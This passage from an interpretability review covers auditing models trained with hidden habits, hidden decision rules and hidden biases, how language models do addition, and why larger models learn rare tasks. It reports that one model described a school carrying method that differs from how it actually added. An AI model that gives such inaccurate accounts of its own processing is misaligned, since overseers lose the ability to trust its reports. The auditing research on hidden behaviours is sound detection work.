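The ranking of the training methods also changed from one habit to another and between the two original models. A result from one model organism may therefore not apply to another with the same behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues measured only whether a tool could reveal that a habit exists, not whether it could describe how the model produces it. The tools generally worked better when they could compare the model with its original version. Shone and Dunlap (2026) could also make this comparison when they found, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*,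 that single neurons help an auditor uncover hidden behaviours.

Unlike these habits, decision rules vary in difficulty. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 models from an earlier collection called Pando. Each model had learned a hidden rule for whether to buy a car, in the form of a decision tree with a depth of one to four. A tree of depth one contains a single question about the car. If the questions are yes-or-no, a tree of depth four has up to four questions in a row and up to 16 endpoints.

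If investigators succeeded less often on these models when the rules were deeper, that would not show that complex rules are harder to read from a network. A deeper rule leaves the investigator more to infer, even if the network represents it clearly. A comparison of two tools or training methods could also be misleading if one of them happened to get deeper rules. Wang and colleagues avoided this second problem by retraining each model on its own rule with preference pairs, then comparing the two versions.

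The original models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", which damaged their other abilities. They kept 86% of the starting model's score for conversation and 47% for natural-looking written reasoning. Retraining repaired much of this damage. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more of its rule could be seen with the logit lens, a tool that translates activity in the middle of a network into the words it would produce if processing stopped there. The logit lens also worked better on the less damaged of 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues.

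The effect of damage varied. Wang and colleagues also audited 163 models with hidden biases in how they answered medical questions. Among models with a racial bias, those that had kept more medical knowledge revealed more about the bias, while among models with a gender bias, those that had kept more conversational ability revealed less. These are correlations, but they add another factor to hold constant, because a narrow task can damage unrelated abilities and so change how readable a model is.

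### How language models add

Arithmetic has an exact rule, and language models are trained on an enormous variety of text, so arithmetic is a good place to look for a general algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found a "bag of heuristics" instead, which suggests that variety was not enough to produce one. They also examined earlier stages of one model's training to see whether the heuristics replaced another mechanism or gave way to one. The heuristics were already the main source of correct answers early in training and developed gradually from there, with nothing like grokking.

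In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59. They found two main routes that run in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. If the estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 fits. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

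The features the model uses to find the last digit of a written sum were also active when it had to add numbers implicitly, such as when working out a year from a journal's volume number. They therefore implement part of the rule of addition in very different contexts, which a memorised answer could not do.

Another 2025 study, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, comes closer to finding a single algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three models with 6 to 8 billion weights each and found that they represent numbers along a helix, which combines several circles with a straight line. The line tracks a number's size, and a circle with a period of 10 tracks its last digit. They argue that the models add by combining the positions of the two numbers, much like the Clock in modular addition, and support this with interventions.

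These accounts may partly describe the same mechanism at different levels, as the Clock and the Pizza may. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 is a simple heuristic on its own, but it could also be part of a circular representation with period 10. But the studies examined different models, so nobody can yet say how much of the disagreement this explains.

In all three accounts, the models get short sums right without carrying digits from right to left. Several partial rules can be enough when their errors differ, because the model gives a wrong answer only if it satisfies every rule. Training on varied text ruled out crude shortcuts, such as always giving a common number, but it did not lead the models to the method a person would expect.

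### Why larger models learn what smaller ones miss

A model can also fail to learn a rule because other tasks take up its capacity. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a standard formula for the error of a language model with N weights and D words or word pieces of training data:

error = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. More data shrinks only the last term. If the formula holds, a small model will be worse than a much larger one, however long it trains. With the published value of α, about 0.46, halving the middle term takes about 4.5 times as many weights.

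To find out what the small models miss, the researchers analysed a simple network that learns several linear tasks at once. Each task depends on a series of features, some more important than others. The value of a feature to the network is

value = (how often its task appears) × (its importance within the task)

A network with room for N features does best by keeping the N most valuable. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and in both tasks the features have an importance of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by task frequency, the common task's four best features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature is worth 0.05. A network with room for four features will therefore learn nothing about the rare task, while one with room for five will also learn the rare task's best feature. Complex tasks are at the same disadvantage, because their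 importance is spread over many features that are each worth little.

The small network could have learned the rare task on its own. Olah's first explanation for the valley was that weak networks can't express the right concepts, but here the network can express them and training still leads it to learn others.

One experiment showed how this happens during training. The researchers withheld the rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then showed it in a concentrated batch, without changing how common it was overall. After each batch, small networks briefly represented the task, but further training on the common tasks erased that representation. Large networks had already learned the common tasks so well that further training on them changed the weights only slightly, so what these networks had learned about the rare task survived until the next batch, and they could build on it.

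Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text with new tasks inserted at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. The larger models also contained more of these tasks' features, and in them, training on one task disturbed the others less. Because the researchers controlled the tasks' frequency and complexity, they could attribute these differences to model size, which is impossible when comparing commercial models that also differ in data and training method.

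This means that adding tasks can make it harder for a network of fixed size to recover the process that generated its data. Each new task makes the others rarer, and the network may not learn the rules behind the rarest ones at all. But the tasks in the theoretical analysis had no features in common, so learning one could never help with another. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the tasks share hidden variables, so adding tasks can help. Ordinary text probably contains both kinds of task, but nobody has measured the proportions.
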